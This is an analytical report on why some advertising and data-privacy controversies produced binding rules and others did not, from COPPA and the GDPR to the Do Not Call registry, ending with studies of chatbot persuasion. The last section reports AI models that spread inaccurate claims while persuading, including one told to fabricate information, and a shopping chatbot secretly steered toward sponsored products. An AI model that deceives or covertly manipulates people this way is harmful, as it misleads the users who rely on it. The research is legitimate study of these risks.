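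Congress did act on children's data, passing the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998. The FTC's rule under the Act took effect in 2000. It requires websites and apps that are directed to children under 13, or that know they are dealing with a child of that age, to obtain a parent's verifiable consent before collecting the child's personal information. In 2013 the FTC extended the rule to cookies and similar identifiers, which brought behavioural targeting within it. In 2019 Google and YouTube paid $170 million to settle allegations that YouTube had tracked viewers of children's channels to target advertisements without their parents' consent.

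The FTC's commissioners voted 5–0 for further changes in January 2025. The FTC now requires a separate consent from parents before a company shares a child's data with others for targeted advertising, so a parent can let a game keep a child's account without agreeing to that sharing. Companies also may not keep children's data indefinitely. They had until 22 April 2026 to comply, according to Mondaq's *FTC Finalizes Amendments to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act Rule* (2025).

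COPPA avoids the questions that defeated the proposed ban on children's television advertising. The FTC has to show that a company collected a child's data without permission, not that the child misunderstood a commercial or that the product did harm. The law also leaves the decision to parents, as the *Washington Post* had wanted in 1978. But it does not limit advertising as such. A website may show a seven-year-old a cereal advertisement because the page is about cartoons, as long as it does not use the child's history to choose the advertisement.

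### Europe's requirement of a legal basis

A company in the European Union needs a legal basis before it can use personal data, whereas an American company can generally use the data unless a law forbids it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and which has applied since 25 May 2018, lists six legal bases. The list comes from a 1995 directive with few changes, but the GDPR increased the possible penalties by allowing fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

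Three of the six legal grounds matter to advertisers: the person's consent, the company's need for the data to perform a contract with that person, and a *legitimate interest* that the person's rights do not outweigh. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that only consent can support auctions like those described above. Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not count. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also doubt that anyone could properly inform people about a system that sends their data to so many firms. Replacing names with code numbers does not take the data outside the regulation, which covers online identifiers that single a person out.

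### What Cambridge Analytica triggered

The best-known scandal about targeting broke in March 2018, two months before the GDPR took effect. Newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained Facebook data through a personality quiz. About 270,000 people had installed the quiz app, but Facebook at the time also let apps collect data about users' friends, so the data may have covered as many as 87 million people. Cambridge Analytica boasted that it could use the data to predict voters' personalities and aim messages at them.

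The EU settled the text of the GDPR two years before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, so the scandal cannot have caused it. The scandal did draw public attention to data protection and lead to penalties under older laws. Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined Facebook £500,000, the most the previous statute allowed. In 2019, the FTC obtained $5 billion from the company for violating a 2012 order against misleading users about privacy. European politicians also cited the scandal when they argued for rules on political advertising.

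Neither regulator had to decide whether the messages had changed any votes. The British regulator's closing letter, in October 2020, reported that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used off-the-shelf tools and that some of its staff were worried by its leaders' public claims about their influence. Godwin (2018), in *Are Facebook's Ads Controlling Us?*, compared the outcry to the one that followed Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* in 1957. Packard had admitted that the persuaders might be overselling their methods, and Godwin wanted the new claims tested before they were used to justify regulating advertising. The data regulators did not need such tests, because Facebook had let an outsider take people's data, whether or not he could use it effectively.

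### Meta runs out of legal grounds

On the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian campaign group noyb filed complaints about Facebook and Instagram. Meta had written personalised advertising into its terms of service and argued that it needed users' data to perform its contract with them. The Irish regulator, which supervises Meta, was inclined to accept this, but regulators in other countries objected, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where they all sit, overruled it. The EDPB's *Facebook and Instagram decisions* (2023) records the resulting fines of €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram, which came more than four and a half years after the complaints.

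In April 2023 Meta switched to the second ground, legitimate interest (William Fry, *Adtech Update CJEU Landmark Data Protection Ruling for Online and Behavioural Advertising*). Three months later, on 4 July, the Court of Justice ruled against it. The case began in 2019, when the German competition authority ordered Meta to stop combining Facebook data with data from elsewhere without consent. The Court held that a contract justifies using data only where the service would be impossible without it. According to IEU Monitoring, it also held that Facebook's need to fund itself through personalised advertising is not a sufficient legitimate interest without the user's consent. Norway's regulator then banned the practice locally, and the EDPB extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area that autumn (New Straits Times, 2023).

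That left consent as the legal basis, and in November 2023 Meta began asking European users either to agree to personalised advertising or to pay from €9.99 a month for an ad-free version. The Court had left room for this when it said that a company might offer people who refuse an equivalent service "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The EDPB said in April 2024 that a large platform offering only those two choices would in most cases not obtain valid consent.

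The fine for "pay or consent" came under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest platforms to protect competition. If people refuse to have their data combined, the Act requires these platforms to offer them a less personalised but equivalent service. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for failing to do so between March and November 2024. By then Meta had added a free option with less personalised advertisements, and in December 2025 it committed to giving European users a clearer choice from January 2026. The EU's answer to Leary's question is therefore roughly the opposite of his, since people who refuse profiling on the largest platforms are entitled to an equivalent service.

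### Bans that consent cannot lift

The EU's Digital Services Act bans some targeted advertising even when users consent to it. The Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to others since February 2024. Platforms may not show advertisements based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors, or to anyone if the profiling uses sensitive data such as health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. In 2024, after campaigners complained and the European Commission asked questions, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by their membership of LinkedIn groups, which could reveal sensitive data.

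The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied since 10 October 2025. A campaign may target people online only with data they provided themselves and explicitly agreed to let it use for political advertising. It may not profile people with sensitive data, and it may not target anyone more than a year below voting age. Every political advertisement must carry a label identifying who paid for it.

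Google responded by announcing in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU. Meta followed in July 2025, calling the requirements unworkable. Leaving cost Meta little, since its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had estimated in 2019 that politicians' advertisements would bring in less than 0.5% of its revenue the next year. Because Meta's decision also covered social issues, charities that had never profiled anybody lost their advertisements too. Parties could still post for free and let the platforms' ranking systems decide who saw the posts.

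### How much does targeting change what people do?

The study most often cited for the power of psychological targeting was published by Sandra Matz and three colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2017. They ran three advertising campaigns on Facebook that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected those who had "liked" things that extraverts or introverts tend to like. In the first campaign, for a beauty retailer, the advertisement for extraverts said "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)" and the one for introverts said "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Across the three campaigns, matching the message to the personality produced up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases.

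The percentages make the effect sound larger than it was. The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million women and produced 390 purchases, about one for every 8,000 women. If the matched and mismatched groups were about the same size, a 50% advantage means about 80 extra sales. A retailer might be pleased with this, since the better-worded advertisement costs no more to show, but it is some way from controlling people's behaviour.

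Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that the study was not a randomised experiment. Facebook's software chooses who in a target group sees each advertisement, and it favours people who seem likely to respond. The people who saw the matching advertisement may therefore have differed from the others in ways unrelated to its wording. Matz and her colleagues answered that the software was very unlikely to explain their results. They may be right, but only random assignment could settle the question.

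The problem affects much of the industry's evidence. Someone who has searched for flights to New York may click on an airline's advertisement and buy a ticket, but may well have bought one anyway. A high click rate may therefore mean only that the software is good at finding people who were already likely to buy. In 2019 Gordon and colleagues compared the results of 15 large randomised experiments on Facebook with estimates from standard non-randomised methods, and found that those methods often overstated the effect of the advertisements.

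Political advertising has had better tests, and they mostly find small effects. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments on 49 political advertisements with 34,000 Americans. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the effect varied little with who was watching. If everybody responds in much the same way, targeting particular audiences adds little.

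Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested targeting by first measuring how different kinds of people responded to various policy advertisements, then using the results to choose one for each person. When all the advertisements concerned the same policy, this had about 70% more effect than simpler strategies, although the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues they studied. Using more than one fact about each person did not increase the effect. This suggests a campaign might get most of the benefit of targeting from knowing only a voter's party or age, without the thousands of data points that Cambridge Analytica advertised.

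Before the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks. The experiment included about 37,000 people on Facebook and 26,000 on Instagram. The researchers detected no effect on participants' knowledge, their opinion of the candidates or whether they voted. This does not rule out an effect too small for the study to detect, which might still matter in a close election.

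### Why data law was the easier route

On this evidence, a regulator that had to prove that targeting changes what people do would have had a weak case in court. Under the GDPR, the Irish regulator needed Meta's terms of service, an account of what Meta did with the data and an argument about the legal basis. It did not have to show that an advertisement had led anyone to buy something, because the infringement was using the data without a valid legal basis.

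Data protection law could be used to regulate behavioural targeting in Europe because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees data protection as a right in itself. Using someone's data without a legal basis therefore violates that right whatever the consequences. Member states also already had data regulators, which the 1995 directive required. Consumer law was available too, but the EU's 2005 directive on unfair practices requires proof of a likely effect on people's decisions, which is hard to get when each person sees a different advertisement.

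American regulators had weaker legal tools. The United States has no general federal privacy statute. People rarely lose money because an airline knows that they looked at flights, so the FTC would struggle to show the substantial injury that its unfairness test requires. Laws that regulate data can also face First Amendment challenges. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling doctors' prescription records for marketing and stopped drug companies from using the records to market their drugs. The Court treated the law as a restriction on speech, partly because it singled out marketing while allowing other uses of the same records.

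Zard argues that manipulation is the most serious problem with behavioural advertising, and that regulators and academics have neglected it by concentrating on privacy. He has a point, since people worried about Cambridge Analytica because they thought somebody could steer their votes. But manipulation is much harder to define than the use of data without consent, and a regulator that has to defend a fine in court against one of the world's richest companies has good reason to base it on consent.

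### What the data rules leave out

| Rule | Applies from | What it restricts | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA rule (US) | 2000, amended 2025 | Collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent | Advertisements chosen to suit the page |
| GDPR (EU) | May 2018 | Using personal data without a legal basis | Targeting people who have validly consented |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | February 2024 for most platforms | Platform advertisements based on profiling minors or on sensitive data | Profiling adults by ordinary interests, with consent |
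| Political advertising regulation (EU) | October 2025 | Targeting political advertisements without explicit consent | Showing everyone the same advertisement |
| Opt Me Out Act (California) | January 2027 | Browsers without an opt-out signal | Targeting people who have not switched it on |

People who consent to tracking give up most of the protection that data protection law offers. Suppose a man who gambles too much clicks "accept" on a betting company's cookie notice. The company's records may then show that he usually gives in late on Friday nights, soon after he is paid. If the company obtained his consent properly, the GDPR does little to regulate whether it should send him a betting advertisement at 11 p.m. on payday. Other laws might, but somebody would have to prove an effect on his decisions.

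Technology can also make targeting possible with less data sharing. Google developed and later abandoned a system in which the browser would analyse its user's habits and reveal to advertisers only which group of similar people the user belonged to. Fewer companies would have held the data, but advertisers could still have targeted people's habits and weaknesses much as before. Zard notes that such methods keep data more confidential without changing what advertisers use it for.

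Finally, some persuasion needs no stored profile. A good salesman can learn what a new customer wants and worries about by talking to her for five minutes. A chatbot can now do the same, and fit its arguments to what a person has just typed. The GDPR still applies if the words relate to an identifiable person, but the company may not need consent to read them, since it cannot answer a question without doing so. A rule against keeping a record of the conversation would not stop the chatbot from persuading the person during it.

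## What separated the cases that ended in binding rules from those that did not?

Britain and the European Union banned subliminal advertising with almost no evidence that it worked, while American regulators had good evidence that commercials misled four-year-olds but failed in their attempt to ban them. How well a technique persuaded people hardly predicted whether a binding rule would follow. It mattered more whether a legislature had given a regulator a specific task, and whether officials could identify a breach without measuring its effect on people's minds. Low costs to industry also helped, though less reliably than one might expect.

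The table compares thirteen outcomes from the four histories. "Binding" includes fines and contracts as well as statutes. The last column shows the time from the trigger to the measure's adoption.

| Outcome | Trigger | What the evidence showed | Who acted | Binding? | Years from alarm to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US broadcasters' ban on subliminal messages, 1957–58 | Vicary's press conference, 1957 | Nothing | Trade association | No, members only | Under 1 |
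| UK Television Act, 1964 | Vicary's press conference, 1957 | Nothing; Vicary had given up his claim | Parliament | Yes | 7 |
| Warnings on US cigarette packs, 1965 | Surgeon General's report, 1964 | Smoking causes lung cancer | FTC, then Congress | Yes | 1 |
| Airtime for anti-smoking messages, 1967 | Banzhaf's complaint, 1966 | Smoking causes lung cancer | FCC | Yes | Under 1 |
| US ban on broadcast cigarette commercials, 1970 | Surgeon General's report, 1964 | Smoking kills; the effect of commercials was an inference | Congress | Yes | 6 |
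| FCC notice on subliminal messages, 1974 | Husker-Du commercial, 1973 | A commercial contained a hidden message, not that it worked | FCC | No | Under 1 |
| KidVid, 1978–81 | Campaigners' petitions, 1977 | Young children misunderstand commercials; no proven link to tooth decay | FTC | No | No rule |
| Children's Television Act, 1990 | FCC's repeal of time limits, 1984 | Young children misunderstand commercials | Congress | Yes | 6 |
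| Joe Camel complaint, 1997–99 | Medical journal studies, 1991 | Children knew the character, not that he recruited smokers | FTC | No | No rule |
| US tobacco settlement, 1998 | Leaked company files, 1994 | What the companies knew and intended | State governments | Yes, by contract | 4 |
| Advertising networks' profiling code, 2000 | FTC workshop, 1999 | Networks profiled people without their knowledge | Advertising networks | No | Under 1 |
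| Digital Services Act bans, 2022 | Cambridge Analytica, 2018, among others | Platforms profiled users, not that this changed their choices | EU legislature | Yes | 4 |
| GDPR fines on Meta, 2023 | noyb's complaints, 2018 | Meta had no valid legal basis | Irish regulator and EDPB | Yes | Almost 5 |

### Proof about the technique and proof about the product

None of the eight binding outcomes rested on proof that a technique persuaded people. An agency needed something close to such proof for the sugar measures in KidVid and for the complaint against Joe Camel, and neither produced a rule. Good proof was not always enough either. In 2001 the Supreme Court accepted that tobacco advertising affected under-age use, but still struck down most of Massachusetts's restrictions as too broad. The best example of evidence leading to binding rules is the WHO's tobacco convention, which requires comprehensive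 bans because studies found that partial ones do little. But countries did not adopt it until 39 years after the Surgeon General's report.

Proof that the product does harm explains more, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for a binding rule. Four of the five cigarette outcomes were binding, and the sugar measures failed partly because the FTC's staff could not say which foods rotted teeth. But the Joe Camel case stalled even though nobody at the FTC doubted that smoking kills. And half of the binding outcomes (the British ban on subliminal messages, the limits on children's advertising and the two European measures on data) did not depend on the product being dangerous.

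A harm can also shrink for reasons unrelated to advertising. Beales notes that the share of American children aged 6 to 17 with no cavities in their permanent teeth rose from 26% when KidVid began to 55% two decades later. He attributes the rise to better dental care and fluoridated water, among other things. If the FTC had banned sugar commercials in 1981, people would probably have given the ban some of the credit.

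### Children as victims

KidVid and the Joe Camel complaint, the two proposals in the table that failed, were both about children. Child victims are therefore not enough to produce a rule, though they do seem to put an issue on the agenda. Buckingham, in *Moving towards regulation*, points out that many of the marketing techniques campaigners attacked in the 1970s had been in use for years without controversy. He thinks children became a proxy for wider arguments, about consumer capitalism on one side and moral decline on the other.

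When rules for children succeeded, the regulator could easily tell which advertisements or companies they covered. Buckingham describes a 1964 FTC ban on advertisements suggesting that a toy robot obeyed its owner's voice, and 1971 orders against Mattel and others over camera angles and editing that flattered their toys. Toy commercials are plainly for children, the Children's Television Act applies to programmes made for children, and the American children's privacy rule applies to websites directed at them. KidVid's ban would have required the FTC to identify children aged six and under in an audience made up mostly of other people.

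### Who had the power to act

A body that already has legal powers, a budget or control over licences can act quickly. The FCC took about six months to order stations to carry anti-smoking messages, because it already controlled their licences. The data regulators that pursued Meta also existed already.

But the FCC had the same power over licences in 1974, when it issued only a notice about subliminal messages. The FTC did worse, working on four of the thirteen outcomes (the cigarette warnings, KidVid, Joe Camel and online profiling) and ending up with no binding rule of its own in any of them. Congress replaced the warning rule with a weaker one, cut back the agency's powers during KidVid and ignored its request for a privacy law.

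The FTC was more successful when Congress had given it specific instructions. It wrote binding rules on children's online data and premium-rate telephone numbers under statutes passed for those purposes. Five of the eight binding outcomes came directly from legislatures. General jurisdiction was therefore a good starting point, but a regulator that relied on it to restrict a large industry risked having its legislature take it away.

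### What the rule cost the industry

Five of the binding outcomes cost little to the companies they restrained. No company had a subliminal advertising business to lose. The 1990 limits on children's advertising were no stricter than the broadcasters' old code. The political scientist Gideon Doron called the broadcast ban on cigarette commercials a neat example of "industry's using regulation for its own purposes". Smokers paid much of the cost of the 1998 settlement through higher prices, and tobacco shares returned more than shares in other companies between 1999 and 2002.

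The pack warnings seem to have cost the companies little too. *The industry effects of information and regulation in the cigarette market* examined the main cigarette companies' share prices from 1950 to 1965 and found no significant effect from the labelling law. It also found that some of the FTC's earlier advertising limits helped the companies, including one that discouraged them from playing on smokers' fears about health. The labelling result is limited evidence, because share prices react only to surprises and investors may have expected the law.

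The explanation also holds for KidVid and the American request for a privacy law, which both threatened large revenues and failed. It does not hold for the 1967 ruling on anti-smoking messages or for the fines on Meta, which targeted the way the company earns most of its money. It also does not explain why the United States adopted no binding rule on subliminal advertising outside alcohol, since such a rule would have hurt nobody.

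Whose losses count also matters. According to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*, CBS and NBC claimed that the 1971 ban had cost them half their advertising revenue. That is hard to believe, since cigarettes were one product among many, but broadcasters certainly lost money, and they sued without success.

How much a rule costs an industry also depends partly on lobbying. Congress made the 1965 cigarette warning mild after the industry resisted the FTC's version. Comparing only the final rules makes the companies look more willing to accept regulation than they were.

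### Who had to prove what

Cases in which the same facts led to opposite results are the clearest evidence that the burden of proof matters. The FTC staff's 1981 report ended the American attempt to ban advertising to young children, but it helped to save Quebec's ban because the Canadian court required less proof from the legislature than American law required from the FTC. The FDA's picture warnings for cigarette packs failed in court when the agency had to show that they would reduce smoking, and a similar set survived a First Amendment challenge when the agency had to show only that people would learn from them.

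The burden of proof fell on different parties in the four cases. For subliminal messages, nobody had to prove an effect. The broadcasters who challenged the cigarette ban in 1971 had to show that Congress had no rational basis for it, which is close to impossible. After 1976, American governments had to justify their restrictions on advertising, and courts struck down several cigarette rules as a result. Under the GDPR, a company has to justify its use of personal data, so regulators and courts only had to find the flaw in each of Meta's arguments. The process was still slow, because Meta kept its advertising running while it was losing.

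A low burden of proof makes it easier for regulators to make mistakes. MacLeod and colleagues admire a checklist that Pertschuk drew up after his term as FTC chairman for judging whether a remedy will work and whether its benefits will substantially exceed its costs. They think the 1964 cigarette rule would pass and KidVid would not. The British ban on subliminal messages would do poorly on benefits, though its costs were also close to zero.

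### A case from outside: the Do Not Call registry

The American Do Not Call registry is a useful check because it restricts a different kind of advertising, unwanted sales calls to people's homes. It grew out of accumulated annoyance rather than a scandal. According to the Tenth Circuit's decision in *Mainstream Marketing Services, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2004), the number of telemarketing calls rose fivefold between 1991 and 2003.

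In 1991 Congress authorised the FCC to set up a national database of people who objected to sales calls. A 1994 statute, which cited an estimated $40 billion a year in losses from telemarketing fraud, let the FTC prohibit calls that a reasonable person would consider abusive of their privacy. Both agencies first tried a milder rule that required each company to keep its own list of people who had asked it not to call. People had to repeat the request to every company, and companies often ignored it. In 2003 the agencies created a single registry of numbers that most commercial callers may not telephone.

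Telemarketers sued over the FTC's do-not-call registry. In September 2003 a federal judge in Oklahoma held that the FTC had no authority to run it, and within days Congress passed a statute confirming that the agency did. A judge in Denver then held that the registry violated the First Amendment because it restricted businesses but not charities. *The Do-not-call List Controversy* describes the reaction as an "enormous political firestorm".

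The Tenth Circuit reversed the Denver ruling in February 2004, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October. The appeal court applied the *Central Hudson* test, which required the government to justify the restriction, but let it rely on "anecdotes, history, consensus, or simple common sense". The judges used the telemarketers' own figures as evidence for the registry. At 2.64 calls a week to each number, the industry would have made about 6.85 billion calls a year to the 50 million numbers already on the list. The court also took the telemarketers' warning that they might lay off up to half their staff as a sign that the registry would work.

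The registry's biggest advantage was that people chose to join it. KidVid's staff had to decide which viewers could not cope with advertising, and then find them. The registry covers only people who have said they do not want the calls, like homeowners who put up a "No Solicitation" sign. The FTC did not have to show that telemarketing persuades anybody, and it did not restrict calls that people wanted.

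The Do Not Call registry supports some of the five explanations and contradicts others. Nobody proved that the technique was especially persuasive, no dangerous product was involved, and children were not the victims. The agencies had existing powers and, more importantly, specific instructions from Congress. The industry expected heavy losses but failed to stop the rule. However, callers with more political support won exemptions. Charities and political campaigns can still call, as can a company that sold the person something in the previous 18 months, unless the person tells it to stop. The registry came twelve years after the 1991 statute.

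The Do Not Call Registry was popular. According to the FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress* (2025), more than 10 million numbers joined in the first four days, and the registry had over 258 million in September 2025. How far it reduced calls is less certain. The FTC cited a survey in which people on the list received 6 calls a month and people not on it received 22. Those who signed up said their calls had fallen by 80%. GAO's *Implementation of the National Do-Not-Call Registry* called that result questionable, and noted that the FTC could not measure the fall because nobody knew how many calls people had received before.

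Technology then weakened the rule. Internet calling made it cheap to dial from anywhere in the world, and callers learned to fake the number that recipients see. Monthly complaints to the FTC about illegal recorded calls rose from about 63,000 in late 2009 to more than 375,000 in fiscal 2017, fell to about 92,000 in fiscal 2024, and rose again to 133,000 the next year. Complaints are a rough guide, since people may get tired of making them. By 2025 the FTC had sued 570 companies and 449 individuals and collected nearly $400 million. But in 2024 a judge dismissed one of its cases against an internet calling provider, holding that the provider was immune under section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for other people's content. The rule may also be limited to voice calls. Law360's *7th Circ. Says TCPA Do-Not-Call Rule Doesn't Cover Texts* reports that a federal appeals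 court has held that the 1991 statute's do-not-call restrictions do not cover text messages.

Soon after the Tenth Circuit's decision, MacLeod and colleagues predicted that a similar registry for email would fail because spammers can hide their identity, work from abroad and send another million messages for almost nothing. Telephone callers later gained the same advantages.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

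Thirteen outcomes are too few to distinguish between five explanations. When Congress banned cigarette commercials, it had proof that the product killed, evidence that the commercials reached children, a broadcast medium that required licenses, and an industry that was willing to stop advertising on air. Any one of these might have been enough, or all of them might have been necessary. The paired cases on burden of proof are more informative because fewer other things differed within each pair, but there are only two pairs, and Canada differs from the United States in more than its constitution.

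Earlier cases also affected later ones. As MacLeod and colleagues point out, the loose unfairness test behind KidVid came from the FTC's 1964 cigarette rule. The reaction against KidVid then left the agency with a narrower test to meet in the Joe Camel case, which made failure there more likely.

The waiting times depend on the starting date. The Children's Television Act came six years after the FCC repealed its limits, but 22 years after Action for Children's Television was founded in 1968.

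All the cases are American or European and all are famous, so the selection favours proposals that caused a fight. MacLeod and colleagues' list of 28 major FTC rulemakings from the 1970s gives a wider view. The agency issued 13 rules, ended 14 proceedings without one, and lost one rule in court. Many of the surviving rules dealt with the terms of a sale, such as a cooling-off period for door-to-door purchases or delivery times for mail order. Every proposal on the advertising of food, medicines or products for children ended without a rule. That suggests KidVid was an extreme example of a common difficulty, at least in the United States.

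A count of binding rules also leaves out voluntary codes that work. In 1999 the FTC found that only half of alcohol companies were following their industry's rule against advertising to audiences in which half or more were under 21. It published the result and recommended changes. Beales reports that compliance was 99% by 2003, and that the industry then lowered the limit on the underage share of the audience to 30%, although companies could not be fined for ignoring the code.

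## How persuasive is conversational AI?

None of the binding rules on earlier persuasion technologies rested on proof that the technique changed people's minds, but much of that proof already exists for conversational AI. In the largest experiments, a chatbot that argues about a political issue for about ten minutes moves people's opinions by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale. A shopping chatbot instructed to favour certain products nearly tripled the share of people who chose one of them. But most of the change in opinion fades within months, and researchers paid nearly everyone who took part.

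### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can persuade people that Britain should build more nuclear power stations. They ask 2,000 people to rate the idea from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). A computer randomly assigns half of them to talk to a chatbot that argues for nuclear power, and the other half, the control group, to talk to a chatbot about gardening. Then everyone rates the idea again.

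If the first group's average rises from 50 to 61 and the control group's from 50 to 52, the effect of the persuasive conversation is 61 minus 52, or 9 points. The control group's two-point rise must come from something else, such as thinking about the question for longer or a story in that day's news. Participants were assigned to the groups at random, so the groups should be alike in other ways.

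An average shift of 9 points does not mean that 9% of people changed sides. Everyone might have moved by 9 points, or three people in ten might have moved by 30 and the rest not at all. Someone who moves from 20 to 29 still opposes nuclear power. If opinions are spread evenly along the scale and everyone moves up by 9 points, about 9% of people cross the midpoint. If nearly everyone starts close to 0 or 100, as many voters do when they rate presidential candidates, hardly anyone crosses it.

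For comparison, the political advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested had an average effect equivalent to a little over 1 point on this scale.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports three experiments in which British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models that argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The preprint counts 76,977 participants and the published version counts 42,357 people, probably because some took part more than once. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

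The most persuasive publicly available model was a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which moved opinion by 11.8 points. An August 2024 version moved it by 8.6. The two were thought to be equal in size but differed in their *post-training*, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points, about half the gap between these two versions.

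The researchers also used about 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's view. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August version of GPT-4o. The most advanced models gained only about 0.6 points. Still, a campaign or a fraudster without a large budget could probably build a chatbot about as persuasive as a leading company's product was the year before.

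The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions on how to argue. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods that psychologists have studied for years did worse than the plain instruction. One recasts the argument in terms of the listener's own moral values, and the other, *deep canvassing*, draws people out about their experiences. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

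Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, and no version of it added as much as 1. The researchers gave some models a participant's starting opinion and the reasons behind it, and trained others on personal details such as age and party. People had feared a larger effect after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. However, even the models without personal data tailored their replies to some extent, because they were responding to what each person had just typed. The test also used far less information than a chatbot might collect over a year of somebody's private conversations.

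Talking with a model persuaded people more than reading a 200-word message it had written. The conversation was 41% more persuasive for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5. A nine-minute conversation contains more information than 200 words, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the back-and-forth.

### The cost in accuracy

A model that makes many claims in quick succession gets more of them wrong. Across all the experiments, an automated check rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, and its ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were rated accurate, against 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who began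 by disagreeing. They also estimated that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 19% across all the experiments.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of arguing this way rather than the reason it works. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A developer could therefore try to make a chatbot more truthful without necessarily making it less persuasive.

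### Voters in three countries

People may hold firmer views about candidates than about policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change candidate preferences in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to support one of the two leading candidates, and rated their candidate preference on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

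In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the effect was not huge but was substantially larger than campaign commercials usually achieve. Some of it remained a month later. In Canada (about 1,500 participants) and Poland (about 2,100), the chatbots moved opposition voters by around 10 points. The largest shift came in a smaller test with 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, an issue most of them had probably thought about less than Trump.

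Here too the chatbots relied mainly on facts and evidence. In all three countries, those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to be truthful. A commentary published alongside the paper, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), called this result uncomfortable because a persuader can spread more inaccuracies for one side than the other without anybody intending it. The participants knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them, which may have put some on their guard but also means they were willing to listen.

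### Chatbots against professional persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI models with that of increasingly skilled people. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 participants exchanged typed messages with a partner without being told whether it was a human or an AI. The table shows the results on political issues, each measured against a control group that chatted about a neutral topic.

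| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of research and 7 of practice | 9.7 |
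| AI models | Instructions to argue with facts | About 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their average rose by about a point after the coaching, too little to rule out chance. None of 275 people had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

The AI's advantage came from speed. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims mattered more than whether they were true. Whether participants thought a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was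 inaccurate.

The contest's format favored the AI. Canvassers do much of their work by talking, but here they had to type to strangers and couldn't copy and paste. A friend, or a doctor the patient already trusts, might do much better.

Changing an opinion is also different from getting somebody to act. Earlier work that the researchers cite found that the most informative conversations were not the best at moving people to political action. So in a fourth experiment they gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7p more, and people who had talked to an AI gave 21p more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. However, it is easier to give away a bonus just received from a researcher than money from a weekly wage.

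### Steering a shopper

Product choices are closer to the concerns of advertising regulators than opinions about railways are. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of nearly 5,500 titles, and told them that they would receive it. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books it offered as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better than the others, and people choosing without any influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

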